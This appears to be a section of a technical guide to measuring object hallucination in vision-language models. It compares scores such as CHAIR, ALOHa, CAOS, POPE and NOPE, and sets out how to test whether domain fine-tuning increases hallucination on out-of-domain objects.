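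The evaluator can replace the standard list, as Dai and colleagues did for each dataset they tested. The warehouse evaluator's list of 100 objects would handle all the captions above. But the score would still not count an invented ladder if "ladder" was not on the list.

A longer list also needs complete labels for more objects. If annotators overlooked the umbrella in photo 3, a model that correctly named it would appear to hallucinate. Rohrbach and colleagues reduced such errors by combining COCO's object labels with the objects named in its human captions. Using either source alone gave hallucination rates that were too high. The labels cover dining tables, for instance, but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and the captions leave out many labelled objects.

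The base model is likely to name more objects, so missing labels would penalise it more. Labels are missing more often for small background objects, many of which are out-of-domain, so the base model could seem to hallucinate more out-of-domain objects than it does. A person should check a sample of the objects scored as hallucinations from both models, without knowing which model wrote which caption.

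String matching also ignores context. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an empty park that a caption calls "a great place for people". CHAIR counts "people" as a hallucination. It would also count "cat" as one if a caption quoted the word from a shirt. CHAIR cannot detect when a model invents a second person next to a real one, because "person" is already on the list of true objects.

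### ALOHa: matching by meaning

Open-vocabulary scores don't use a fixed list of objects. *ALOHa* first uses a language model (GPT-3.5 in the main experiments) to extract the visible objects from the caption and from human reference captions. The model keeps adjectives and leaves out things such as sounds or emotions. An object detector then adds the objects it finds in the photograph to the reference objects.

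The method next allows for vagueness and uncertainty. If a reference contains "white shirt", the method also adds "shirt" to the reference list, so a caption that mentions only a shirt is not penalized, while "purple shirt" still gets a lower score. Objects that the caption describes as only possibly present do not lower its score. If the caption contains "a fork or a knife", only one of the two has to be present.

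An embedding model then computes how similar each object in the caption is to each object in the references, on a scale from 0 to 1. For photo 2, the similarities might look like this (invented figures):

| In the caption | Reference: hand truck | Reference: box | Reference: guitar |
|---|---|---|---|
| hand truck | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| box | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| pallet | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The Hungarian method, a standard assignment algorithm, pairs each object in the caption with a different reference object so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Here it matches hand truck with hand truck and box with box, which leaves the pallet with the guitar, for a total of 2.1. Each object's score is the similarity of its pair, and the caption's score is the lowest of these, 0.1. If objects could share a reference, the pallet would have matched the box at 0.6 and looked much less like a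 hallucination.

One-to-one matching fails when the references are incomplete. According to Wysoczańska and colleagues, ALOHa ignores any caption objects left unmatched when the references run out. If nobody had listed the guitar, the pallet would go unmatched and the caption would score a perfect 1.0. They also point out that the method favours short captions, so ALOHa doesn't remove the length problem.

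*ALOHa* reports that it "correctly identifies 13.6% more hallucinated objects" than CHAIR on HAT, a set of COCO captions in which experts marked the errors. The 13.6% is a difference in percentage points. In captions with hallucinations, ALOHa gave its lowest score to a hallucinated object 20.3% of the time, while CHAIR correctly flagged at least one 6.7% of the time. Both figures are low, partly because HAT also includes wrong verbs and relations.

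The second comparison used nocaps captions in which the researchers had swapped one object for another. ALOHa located the swapped object in 45.2% of them and CHAIR in 14.4%. ALOHa did about equally well in all three nocaps groups, with 47% for in-domain and near-domain photographs and 49% for out-of-domain ones, so a gap between domains is less likely to come from the detector itself.

The result was reversed on FOIL, a similar test built from COCO's own objects, where CHAIR located 79% of the swaps and ALOHa only 40%. String matching is evidently the better method when its list covers the objects. For the warehouse, it makes sense to use CHAIR with the evaluator's 100 objects and an open-vocabulary method for everything else.

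ALOHa's scores also depend on a language model that its provider can change or withdraw. The scores are degrees of similarity, so the evaluator has to choose a threshold before counting hallucinations. Depending on the threshold, calling a samovar a "container" could count as a hallucination or not.

### Checking objects without references

Datta and Sundararaman's method, CAOS, can check objects that have no labels. Rules first find the known objects in a caption, and a language model then adds any that the rules missed. In 100 hand-checked captions, the rules alone found 59% of the objects. With the language model, the method found all of them, and 97% of the items it extracted were objects. The few errors were words like "night" in "night scene".

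Labels show whether the known objects are in the image. For every other object, four VLMs vote on whether it is present, and a tie counts as absent. On 259 objects outside COCO's classes, the vote was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the best single model.

That accuracy test used captions from Multimodal-GPT, which was not one of the four voters. But the main experiments also scored captions from the four voters, so each model's votes counted in scoring its own captions. A model that hallucinates teacups in a caption could also vote that they are present. The warehouse evaluator should exclude both the base model and the fine-tuned model from the vote and use current VLMs, since the original four date from 2023.

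CAOS then looks for a source of each hallucination. It converts the hallucinated object $h$ into an embedding $E(h)$ and finds the most similar object in a comparison set $S$:

$$\text{CAOS}_S(h) = \max_{o \in S} \cos\big(E(h), E(o)\big)$$

The method uses three sets: the true objects in the image ($T$), the true objects plus any that the caption named earlier ($X$), and the three most frequent objects in the training data ($K$). LLaVA's average scores were 0.38 for $T$, 0.41 for $X$ and 0.50 for $K$. All five models in the study scored highest for $K$, and the effect was stronger for invented COCO objects than for others. In a separate count, 20% of LLaVA's hallucinations were the object that most often accompanied something already named in the caption.

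To apply this to fine-tuning, the evaluator should take $K$ from the fine-tuning captions and compute the score for both the base model and the fine-tuned model. If the base model hallucinates objects that resemble a variety of things, while the fine-tuned model hallucinates mostly objects that resemble forklifts and pallets, the fine-tuning captions probably influenced the fine-tuned model's hallucinations. A high score for the fine-tuned model alone would be weaker evidence, because many objects a model might plausibly hallucinate in a warehouse are similar to a pallet.

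OVFact, a method by Wysoczańska and colleagues, checks captions with an object detector and a segmentation model, whereas CAOS uses a vote. A language model extracts the objects from a caption, and the two tools search for each one in the photograph. Precision is the share of extracted objects that either tool finds. To measure coverage, OVFact finds the closest match in the caption for each reference object and averages the similarities. The reference objects can come from human captions or from running the tools over a vocabulary of 2,792 objects.

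On captions from four VLMs, OVFact's precision score agreed with human judgments 72.1% of the time, compared with 48.6% for ALOHa. But the tools OVFact relies on found only 72% of the objects that people had described in DOCCI and 79% in the other dataset. If a model named one of the missed objects, OVFact would count it as a hallucination. The OVFact paper warns that specialised images will need specialised tools, which applies to the warehouse if the detector recognises guitars more reliably than hand trucks.

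### POPE: asking about one object at a time

Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid the effects of caption length and parsing. It poses questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the objects are present and half are absent, and the absent ones come from one of three sampling methods:

- **Random:** any object that is not in the image.
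- **Popular:** the objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset but not in this image.
- **Adversarial:** the absent objects that most often appear together with those in the image.

The original test uses 500 COCO photographs, with six questions per photograph for each sampling method. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a version that adds the A-OKVQA and GQA datasets, for a total of 27,000 questions.

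Let $r$ be the share of present objects to which the model answers "yes", and $h$ the share of absent objects to which it answers "yes". The second number is the hallucination rate, though papers seldom print it. With equal numbers of present and absent objects, the usual scores are:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{r + 1 - h}{2} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2r}{1 + r + h} \qquad \text{"yes" share} = \frac{r + h}{2}$$

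A model that always answers "no" has $r = h = 0$. It never hallucinates, but its accuracy is 50% and its F1 is zero. The table compares it with three other hypothetical models.

| Model | "Yes" to present objects ($r$) | "Yes" to absent objects ($h$) | Accuracy | F1 | "Yes" share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Always "yes" | 100% | 100% | 50% | 66.7% | 100% |
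| Cautious | 60% | 0% | 80% | 75% | 30% |
| Eager | 100% | 50% | 75% | 80% | 75% |

F1, the main score in the POPE paper, favours models that answer "yes". The eager model gets a higher F1 than the cautious one, even though it answers "yes" for half of the absent objects and the cautious model does so for none. If fine-tuning made a model more cautious, its F1 could fall while it hallucinated less. A real example of the always-"yes" row is Multimodal-GPT, which answered "yes" to every popular and adversarial question.

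When a paper gives accuracy and the "yes" share, a reader can work out the hallucination rate:

$$h = \text{"yes" share} - \text{accuracy} + 0.5$$

For InstructBLIP on COCO, this gives a false-positive rate of 16.5% on random questions, 31.2% on popular ones and 44.6% on adversarial ones. Recall, $r$, stayed between 93% and 94% on all three. Accuracy therefore fell from 88.7% on random questions to 74.4% on adversarial ones almost entirely because the model accepted more absent objects.

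Li and colleagues argue that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. LLaVA's POPE F1 ranged only from 66.7% to 68.7% across four wordings of the question, while its CHAIR$_i$ ranged from 10.5% to 18.8% across four captioning prompts. This is weak evidence, because LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the POPE questions under the standard wording. A model that answers "yes" to nearly every question will have an F1 of about 67% however the question is worded.

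MiniGPT-4's results are better evidence that answers and captions agree. The model answered "no" for 1,445 objects and named only five of them in its captions. Of the 1,034 objects it did name, it confirmed 961 when asked. The remaining 7% show that the two formats can still disagree about the same object.

### Adapting POPE to in-domain and out-of-domain objects

POPE's sampling should use object frequencies and co-occurrences from a general dataset, not from the fine-tuning captions. Out-of-domain objects never occur in those captions, so they would never qualify as popular or adversarial, and the in-domain and out-of-domain groups would be unbalanced. Each group also needs equal numbers of present and absent cases, because the formulas above depend on that balance.

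For photographs without labels, Li and colleagues used a segmentation tool to find the objects. The models kept the same ranking, but their scores changed. MiniGPT-4's F1 on adversarial questions dropped from 71.4% to 62.7%, which Li and colleagues attribute to the tool's finer divisions. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if both models answer questions built from the same labels.

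Some answers contain neither "yes" nor "no". If a script counts every answer without a "yes" as a "no", it marks "I can't tell" as correct when the object is absent. The evaluator should count such answers separately, which is also necessary for scoring abstention.

POPE tests only whether objects are present. *H-POPE* (2024) adds questions about attributes, including attributes that belong to a different object in the same image. NOPE tests absence with questions whose correct answers are negative pronouns.

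### Newer benchmarks and the choice of score

Several benchmarks correct particular faults in these measures. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* describes two earlier ones: OpenCHAIR extends CHAIR's vocabulary by generating new captions and images, while CC-Eval adds coverage to CHAIR and uses GPT-4 to assess detailed captions. RePOPE corrects POPE's labelling errors.

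Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, argue that single captions and isolated questions miss errors that appear in conversation. In their framework, CEDI, a language model plays a user with a goal, such as finding a parking space. It asks ordinary questions and follow-ups, along with questions about plausible but absent objects and questions with false premises. A grader then converts the vision-language model's answers into a graph of objects, attributes and relations and compares it with a graph of the image, counting both inventions and omissions.

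Human annotators found hallucinations in 38.3% of LLaVA-1.5's sentences under CEDI, compared with 18.3% in ordinary captions. For InternVL3-8B, a newer model, the figures were 26.6% and 15.0%. Questions with false premises produced the highest hallucination rate per turn. With their earlier answers in context, models hallucinated about 30% of the objects they mentioned later in the conversation, compared with 21–25% without those answers.

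The study also compared automatic scores with the number of hallucinations that people counted in 50 conversations per model. Across four models, the correlation ranged from −0.32 to 0.04 for CHAIR$_i$ and from 0.22 to 0.33 for the graph score. The human counts included attributes, relations and text, which CHAIR leaves out, so the low correlation doesn't show that CHAIR fails at its own task. CHAIR$_i$ is also a proportion, so it need not follow a raw count. The graph score's advantage is modest too, given so few conversations. Rohrbach and colleagues had earlier found CHAIR useful as a supplement, since adding it to CIDEr raised the correlation with people's ratings of captions from 0.28 to 0.32.

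The warehouse comparison needs more than one score. Each question below should be answered for both models and, where it involves objects, separately for in-domain and out-of-domain objects.

| Question | Score | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the named objects are invented? | CHAIR$_i$, with the evaluator's own list | Objects named per caption |
| How many captions contain an invention? | CHAIR$_s$ | Average caption length |
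| How many of the true objects does the model name? | Coverage | CHAIR$_i$ |
| Does the model invent objects outside the list? | ALOHa if the references are complete, otherwise the CAOS vote or OVFact | A sample checked by hand |
| Do the inventions resemble frequent training objects? | CAOS$_K$, with frequencies from the fine-tuning text | The base model's score |
| Does the model accept absent objects when asked? | POPE's share of "yes" answers to absent objects | Recall, "yes" share and unclear answers |
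| Does it hallucinate more in a conversation? | CEDI | Results with and without earlier turns |

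## Comparing a fine-tuned model with a general one

A fine-tuned model may hallucinate more on out-of-domain objects than on in-domain ones even if fine-tuning did not cause the difference. The out-of-domain objects might be harder to recognise, or they might be more plausible in the scenes where they are absent. The evaluator gives the base model the same test to separate these effects from the effect of fine-tuning.

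Most published studies compare a fine-tuned model with a general model from another developer, rather than with the model it was fine-tuned from. Comparing models from different developers helps a buyer choose between them, but it can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the models also differ in their encoders, language models and earlier training.

### The controlled comparison

The comparison uses $h$, the hallucination rate from yes-or-no questions. The evaluator measures it four times, for the base model ($B$) and the fine-tuned model ($F$) on in-domain objects and on out-of-domain objects. Each model has a gap between the two groups, and the quantity of interest is the difference between the gaps:

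$$D = (h_{F,\text{out}} - h_{F,\text{in}}) - (h_{B,\text{out}} - h_{B,\text{in}})$$

The base model never saw the fine-tuning captions, so the gap between its hallucination rates on out-of-domain and in-domain objects shows how much harder the out-of-domain objects were before fine-tuning. Subtracting that gap from the fine-tuned model's gap leaves the part that appeared during fine-tuning.

Suppose the warehouse evaluator takes 200 new photographs, half in a warehouse and half in homes and streets. For each photograph, both models answer ten questions about absent in-domain objects and ten about absent out-of-domain ones. The invented results are:

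| Model | "Yes" to absent in-domain objects | "Yes" to absent out-of-domain objects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 240 of 2,000 (12%) | 2 points |
| Fine-tuned | 160 of 2,000 (8%) | 360 of 2,000 (18%) | 10 points |

Fine-tuning reduced hallucination of in-domain objects (forklifts and pallets) by 2 points and increased hallucination of out-of-domain objects (guitars and umbrellas) by 6, so $D$ is 8 points. A test with only in-domain objects would have shown an improvement.

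The four rates belong in the results next to $D$, because very different changes can produce the same $D$. If the in-domain rate had fallen from 10% to 2% and the out-of-domain rate had stayed at 12%, $D$ would also be 8 points, even though neither rate had risen.

Both models should receive the same photographs at the same resolution, with the same question and decoding settings. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, is a sensible default because it removes the randomness of sampling. If the fine-tuned model works well only with the wording used in its training, the evaluator can run the test with that wording and with a neutral one, and report both results. For captions, the same formula works with CHAIR$_i$ in place of $h$, as long as the two models' captions mention similar numbers of objects. If the fine-tuned model's captions mention almost no out-of-domain objects,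 its out-of-domain CHAIR$_i$ will be unstable, and the questions are more informative.

This design doesn't show whether the narrow data caused the change or whether any further training would have done the same. To find out, the developer can train a third model by fine-tuning the base model with the same settings and number of steps on 20,000 captions of varied photographs. If this model also hallucinates more guitars than the base model, the increase is not specific to the warehouse captions. Repeating the warehouse fine-tuning with two or three different random seeds also helps, since a single run may be unusual.

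### How much of the difference could be chance

The 8,000 answers in the warehouse test are not independent. A cluttered photograph may produce several wrong answers from both models, so treating every answer as a separate observation would usually make the result look too certain. A bootstrap can keep each photograph's answers together:

1. Draw 200 photographs at random from the 200, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
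2. Keep all 40 answers for each photograph drawn, 20 from each model.
3. Compute $D$ from these answers.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The width of the interval depends on how much the photographs differ. For each photograph, let $d$ be the fine-tuned model's extra "yes" answers on out-of-domain objects minus its extra "yes" answers on in-domain objects. The average $d$ here is 0.8 out of ten questions, or 8 points. If its standard deviation across photographs is 2.1, the interval extends about $1.96 \times 2.1/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.29$ questions, or 2.9 points, on either side of the average. The bootstrap would therefore give an interval of roughly 5 to 11 points.

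That interval applies to other photographs of the same 100 objects, not to other objects. Suppose three of the 40 out-of-domain objects account for the entire increase, each with 40 extra "yes" answers out of 50 questions, while the other 37 did not change. Resampling the 40 objects instead of the photographs would draw those three a total of zero to seven times in most repetitions. Each draw adds 2 points to $D$, and the in-domain improvement adds another 2, so the interval would be about 2 to 16 points. The evaluator could fairly conclude that fine-tuning increased hallucination on this set of objects, but would have a poor estimate of the increase for objects in general. Listing the change for each object would reveal the problem.

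### Captioners fine-tuned on COCO

Dai and colleagues tested several COCO-tuned captioners on COCO and on out-of-domain photographs from nocaps. Some also had a second round of fine-tuning that rewarded high CIDEr scores.

| Captioner | CIDEr round | COCO CIDEr | COCO CHAIR$_i$ | COCO CHAIR$_s$ | nocaps CIDEr | nocaps CHAIR$_i$ | nocaps CHAIR$_s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinVL Base | No | 129.3 | 5.3% | 10.0% | 83.1 | 12.1% | 21.2% |
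| VinVL Base | Yes | 140.4 | 5.7% | 10.9% | 87.5 | 17.4% | 32.1% |
| BLIP Base | No | 133.3 | 4.9% | 8.9% | 112.1 | 6.6% | 10.5% |
| BLIP Large | No | 136.7 | 4.7% | 8.8% | 115.3 | 6.4% | 10.5% |
| OFA Large | No | 140.5 | 4.7% | 8.9% | 103.2 | 6.4% | 10.2% |
| OFA Large | Yes | 149.5 | 4.2% | 8.1% | 113.1 | 7.1% | 12.4% |

Every captioner hallucinated more on nocaps than on COCO. The table has no scores from before the COCO fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that the fine-tuning caused this. The two tests also use different photographs and object lists.

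The CIDEr round, however, has scores from before and after, so the controlled comparison applies. VinVL's CHAIR$_i$ rose by 0.4 points on COCO and 5.3 on nocaps, which gives a $D$ of 4.9 points. OFA's fell by 0.5 points on COCO and rose by 0.7 on nocaps, so its $D$ is 1.2. The differences between the class lists largely cancel out, because each model was scored on the same two tests before and after. This is some of the better evidence that further training on familiar material can increase hallucination elsewhere while changing it little, or even reducing it, on the familiar material. It comes from only two models, and neither result has an interval.

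CIDEr rose on nocaps in both cases, so the score that developers watched improved while the captions became less accurate. The training method helps explain how. In self-critical sequence training, the model samples a caption $\hat{y}$ and also writes a greedy caption $\bar{y}$, and both receive a CIDEr score $r$. Training then follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \approx -\big(r(\hat{y}) - r(\bar{y})\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\hat{y})$$

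A sampled caption becomes more probable if it scored higher than the greedily decoded one and less probable if it scored lower. CIDEr compares sequences of one to four words with those in the reference captions and gives more weight to sequences that are rare across the dataset. A false object lowers the score only because its words don't match the references, and a good match elsewhere in the caption can make up for it.

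This can reward guessing. Suppose, hypothetically, that adding "with a mirror on top" to the caption of a dresser gains 10 CIDEr points when the references mention a mirror and loses 4 when they don't. Adding the phrase raises the expected score if the chance of a match is above $4/14$, or 29%. At a 30% chance, a model that always adds it will invent a mirror seven times out of ten and still raise its average score. Dai and colleagues give a real example in which OFA described "a dresser with a bunch of drawers on it" before the CIDEr round and added a nonexistent mirror afterwards.

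Dai and colleagues suspect that the training favours plausible words, and that the effect is stronger out of domain because models are less confident about unfamiliar things. This explanation fits the results, though they did not test it directly.

Earlier training also seems to matter a great deal. In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues attached eight different image encoders to the same BERT-based text decoder and fine-tuned each combination on COCO. The best of these captioners had a CHAIR$_i$ of 6.4% on COCO and 24.2% on nocaps, while BLIP Large had 4.7% and 6.4%. Before it was fine-tuned on COCO, BLIP had been trained on 129 million image-text pairs, which included COCO's captions. BLIP also has a different design, so the size of its earlier training may explain only part of the difference.

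### Captioners beside instruction-tuned models

In the POPE study, Li and colleagues compared captioners of this kind with early instruction-tuned VLMs. The table lists the COCO scores of four captioners and of four instruction-tuned models that were asked for "a short caption".

| Model | Type | Average length in words | CHAIR$_i$ | CHAIR$_s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR Base | COCO captioner | Not reported | 7.1% | 13.0% |
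| VinVL Large | COCO captioner | Not reported | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| OFA Large | COCO captioner | Not reported | 4.7% | 8.9% |
| BLIP Large | COCO captioner | Not reported | 4.7% | 8.8% |
| InstructBLIP | Instruction-tuned | 9 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| MultiModal-GPT | Instruction-tuned | 12 | 11.1% | 15.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Instruction-tuned | 25 | 6.7% | 9.5% |
| LLaVA | Instruction-tuned | 64 | 10.5% | 32.7% |

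Caption length explains much of the difference in the sentence score between LLaVA and the captioners, so that comparison alone doesn't show that general instruction tuning triples or quadruples hallucination. LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT had almost the same error rate per named object, but LLaVA's captions were about five times as long, and more than twice as many contained an invented object.

Differences in caption length don't fully explain the differences in hallucination. COCO captions are about ten words long, so the captioners probably wrote about as much as InstructBLIP and MultiModal-GPT. Compared with the best captioner, InstructBLIP had roughly half the CHAIR$_i$ and MultiModal-GPT had more than double. MiniGPT-4 wrote considerably longer captions than those two models, but its CHAIR$_i$ was still within the captioners' range. Whether a model is fine-tuned or general therefore doesn't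 predict which will hallucinate more, at least among these models from 2020 to 2023.

InstructBLIP is also an imperfect example of a general model, because its instruction data included COCO captions. It therefore had some of the same narrow training on COCO objects as the captioners, along with a lot of other training. Anyone comparing a "fine-tuned" model with a "general" one should first search both models' training data for the test's object names.

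### A general model has a gap too

Nath and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on 500 nocaps photographs before applying their own method. Under greedy decoding, its CHAIR$_i$ was 24.0% on near-domain photographs, which contain at least one COCO object, and 34.0% on out-of-domain ones. LLaVA-1.5 is a general instruction-tuned model, so a ten-point gap can occur without domain fine-tuning. Without a base model for comparison, an evaluator who found the same gap in a fine-tuned model might well blame the fine-tuning.

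The two sentence scores were nearly equal, at 63.3% and 64.2%. One explanation is that the model invented about as many objects in both groups but named fewer recognisable objects in the out-of-domain photographs. One invented object per caption gives a CHAIR$_i$ of 24% if the caption names 4.2 objects and 34% if it names 2.9. The evaluator therefore needs the raw counts to tell whether a higher percentage means more invented objects.

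These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Dai and colleagues. Nath and colleagues merged the nocaps classes into 90 categories instead of 139, and LLaVA-1.5 writes much longer captions than BLIP. The nocaps photographs may also have been blurred. Nath and colleagues used heavily blurred images for most of their additional analyses and don't specify whether these photographs were clean. LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR$_i$ on COCO was 13.1% with clean images and 21.2% with blurred ones, so the near-domain result of 24.0% looks more like a result from blurred images. LLaVA-1.5's instruction data also relies heavily on COCO images, so COCO objects are in-domain for this model too.

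### When the fine-tuned captioner writes at length

Google's *PaliGemma 2* (2024) allows a comparison in which the fine-tuned models don't benefit from short captions. The researchers fine-tuned PaliGemma 2 on DOCCI, whose human-written descriptions average 136 words. People then judged whether the image supported each sentence that the models wrote about 100 DOCCI photographs. The score covers every kind of factual error, including wrong colours, wrong positions and invented objects.

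| Model | Training | Characters per description | Sentences per description | Unsupported sentences | Unsupported sentences per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP 7B | General | 510 | 4.0 | 42.6% | 3.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | General | 395 | 4.2 | 40.6% | 4.3 |
| VILA 7B | General | 871 | 8.6 | 28.6% | 2.8 |
| PaLI 5B | DOCCI | 1,065 | 11.3 | 32.9% | 3.5 |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | DOCCI | 529 | 7.7 | 28.4% | 4.1 |
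| PaliGemma 2 10B | DOCCI | 521 | 7.5 | 20.3% | 2.9 |

The fine-tuned models do well on the share of unsupported sentences. The 10B version of PaliGemma 2 has half the rate of LLaVA-1.5, although its descriptions are longer. But PaliGemma 2 writes short sentences, about 69 characters on average compared with 128 for InstructBLIP, and a short sentence is less likely to contain a mistake. The last column roughly adjusts for sentence length, using the published averages. InstructBLIP then does better than the 3B version of PaliGemma 2, and VILA does about as well as the 10B version. The adjustment may overcorrect, because a long sentence with two mistakes counts only once.

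The choice of photographs also favours the fine-tuned models. The researchers used human ratings on the 100 photographs to select the most accurate versions, retrained those on more DOCCI data, and rated the retrained models on the same photographs. They did not select the general models this way. More importantly, DOCCI is in-domain for every model trained on it. The comparison supports the claim that narrow training on careful descriptions can produce accurate descriptions of similar photographs, but it included no out-of-domain group, so it cannot support broader claims.

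The choice of general model also matters. The *DOCCI* dataset paper (2024) compared a fine-tuned PaLI 5B with InstructBLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V. PaLI included more detail than any of them, but GPT-4V was more precise. GPT-4V was the strongest general model in the comparison, and developers in 2026 can choose much stronger ones. PaLI had not been trained to write captions before this fine-tuning, so comparing its scores before and after would have meant little.

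### Questions about things that aren't there

Questions about absent objects can be open-ended, unlike POPE's yes-or-no questions. In *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Lovenia, Dai and colleagues (2023) used questions such as "Where is the spoon in the picture?" for pictures without a spoon. The correct answer is a negative word such as "none", "nobody" or "nowhere".

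Such cases made up only about 0.4% of existing question sets, so the researchers generated 29,500 more from Open Images photographs. ChatGPT received each photograph's caption and object labels and listed objects that the caption didn't mention, some closely related to the scene and others not. The researchers inserted these objects into human-written question templates, and ChatGPT paraphrased the results. Human checkers judged about 92% of 150 sampled questions valid. The test set combined 14,773 of the new questions with 3,210 from existing datasets.

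The comparison uses two scores. Exact-match accuracy requires the same word as the reference answer, while negative-pronoun accuracy accepts any word on a fixed list of eight negative answers. The table shows negative-pronoun accuracy for all questions and exact-match accuracy separately for the two sources.

| Model | Group in the study | Negative-pronoun accuracy, all questions | Exact match, existing questions | Exact match, new questions |
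|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | Few-shot | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| PromptCap | Zero-shot | 1.67% | 3.61% | 0.42% |
| BLIP-2 | Zero-shot | 5.25% | 4.39% | 2.11% |
| BLIP | Fine-tuned | 6.48% | 5.95% | 1.60% |
| ALBEF | Fine-tuned | 8.18% | 19.31% | 1.86% |
| OFA | Fine-tuned | 8.21% | 3.24% | 2.75% |
| InstructBLIP | Fine-tuned | 17.69% | 21.40% | 5.08% |
| GIT | Fine-tuned | 17.92% | 34.89% | 4.00% |

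Across all ten models, negative-pronoun accuracy ranged from 0.02% to 5.25% for the zero-shot and few-shot group and from 6.47% to 17.92% for the fine-tuned group. The fine-tuned models were trained on visual question answering in general, so the result concerns a familiar type of question, and the study doesn't separate in-domain from out-of-domain objects. The study's text lists InstructBLIP as zero-shot, but its tables list it as fine-tuned. We would call it a general instruction-tuned model.

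InstructBLIP can be compared fairly closely with BLIP-2, also in the table, because it is an instruction-tuned version of that model and the two tested here are the same size. InstructBLIP's negative-pronoun accuracy was 17.69%, compared with 5.25% for BLIP-2. On ordinary questions about things in the image, its exact-match accuracy was 40.62%, compared with 19.84%. Instruction tuning evidently helped it answer questions in the expected form, which could account for part of the improvement on absent objects.

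The scoring rule makes the form of an answer especially important. Lovenia and colleagues acknowledge that a model that answers "There is no spoon in the picture" gets zero on all of their measures. A model trained on question-answering datasets has learned to answer in one or two words, while a more general model is more likely to write a full sentence. OpenFlamingo's results on ordinary questions suggest that it lost marks this way, since it had the lowest exact-match accuracy of the ten models, at 14.29%, but the highest score on METEOR, which credits partial matches. Its score of 0.02% on absent objects therefore can't be read as a hallucination rate of 99.98%.

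GIT's fall from 34.89% on the existing questions to 4.00% on the new ones is harder to interpret. Lovenia and colleagues attribute such drops mainly to wording. Their questions are more varied than those in the older datasets, and models scored lower on datasets with more diverse wording, with correlations between −0.65 and −0.8. This evidence comes from only seven sources of absent-object questions, which also differ in their photographs and in how people or programs chose the absent objects.

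Overlap with training data could produce the same pattern. About 91% of the existing questions come from two datasets, VQAv2 and Visual7W, and VQAv2 is a standard training set for question answering. The test questions would be new to the model, but the photographs, annotators and typical answers would be familiar. If so, models fine-tuned on this material should lose the most accuracy, and GIT, ALBEF and InstructBLIP did lose 16 to 31 points. BLIP lost only about 4 and OFA less than 1, which fits the overlap explanation less well. The zero-shot models' accuracy was already too low for their results to help decide between the two explanations.

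The choice of negative word may also contribute. GIT's overall exact-match accuracy was 9.51%, while its negative-pronoun accuracy was 17.92%, so nearly half of its correct negative answers used a different word from the reference, such as "nothing" for "none". If the older datasets favour a particular word, models trained on them will match the reference more often on those datasets.

An experiment could separate these factors by rewording the VQAv2 questions in the style of the new ones, keeping the photographs and answers the same, and accepting any clear denial as correct. A large drop in accuracy would support the wording explanation. If accuracy held up, GIT's high score on the older questions would more likely come from familiar photographs and answers. The warehouse evaluator can avoid most of this difficulty by using questions that neither model saw in training and having a person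 or a language model judge whether each answer denies the object.

### Medical specialists against general models

More recent evidence comes from medicine, where domain fine-tuning is common. In *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities*, Cao and Peng (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions about CT scans, MRI scans, chest X-rays, heart traces and pathology slides. A quarter of the questions test ordinary image understanding. The rest are paired with the wrong type of image, contain a false assumption about the image, or explicitly suggest an incorrect clinical claim.

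| Model | Type | Ordinary questions | Wrong image type | False premise | False suggestion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | Medical | 51.2% | 52.4% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 64.8% | 97.6% | 74.8% | 19.6% | 64.2% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Medical | 22.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 7.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | General | 42.8% | 48.8% | 52.0% | 17.6% | 40.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | Medical | 51.2% | 86.0% | 70.0% | 21.2% | 57.1% |
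| Qwen2-VL-7B | General | 55.6% | 80.8% | 20.0% | 3.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 62.8% | 98.8% | 92.0% | 38.0% | 72.9% |

Cao and Peng compare models of the same size and find that the general ones do better on every type of image. They say medical fine-tuning may be "an illusion of progress", because a model may gain medical knowledge but lose its resistance to misleading questions. That could explain the scores, which are useful to someone choosing between MedGemma-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B whatever their cause.

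These comparisons are weak evidence about fine-tuning because they don't pair the medical models with the general models they were built from. Google built MedGemma on its Gemma 3 models, so Gemma 3 4B would be the natural comparison for MedGemma-4B. LLaVA-Med first appeared before LLaVA-1.5 and didn't start from it. General models can also differ from each other by as much as the supposed effect of medical training. Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 20% of the false premises, while Qwen3-VL-8B, from a later generation of the same general-purpose family, rejected 92%. That 72-point difference is the same size as the one between MedGemma-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B on the same questions.

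MedGemma-27B did no better than the 4B version on ordinary questions, but it rejected 70% of the false premises, compared with 2.4% for the 4B version. Medical training evidently doesn't prevent a model from rejecting false premises, at least at the larger size. Cao and Peng ranked all ten models across 20 combinations of image and question type and found no statistically significant differences between MedGemma-27B and the three highest-scoring general models.

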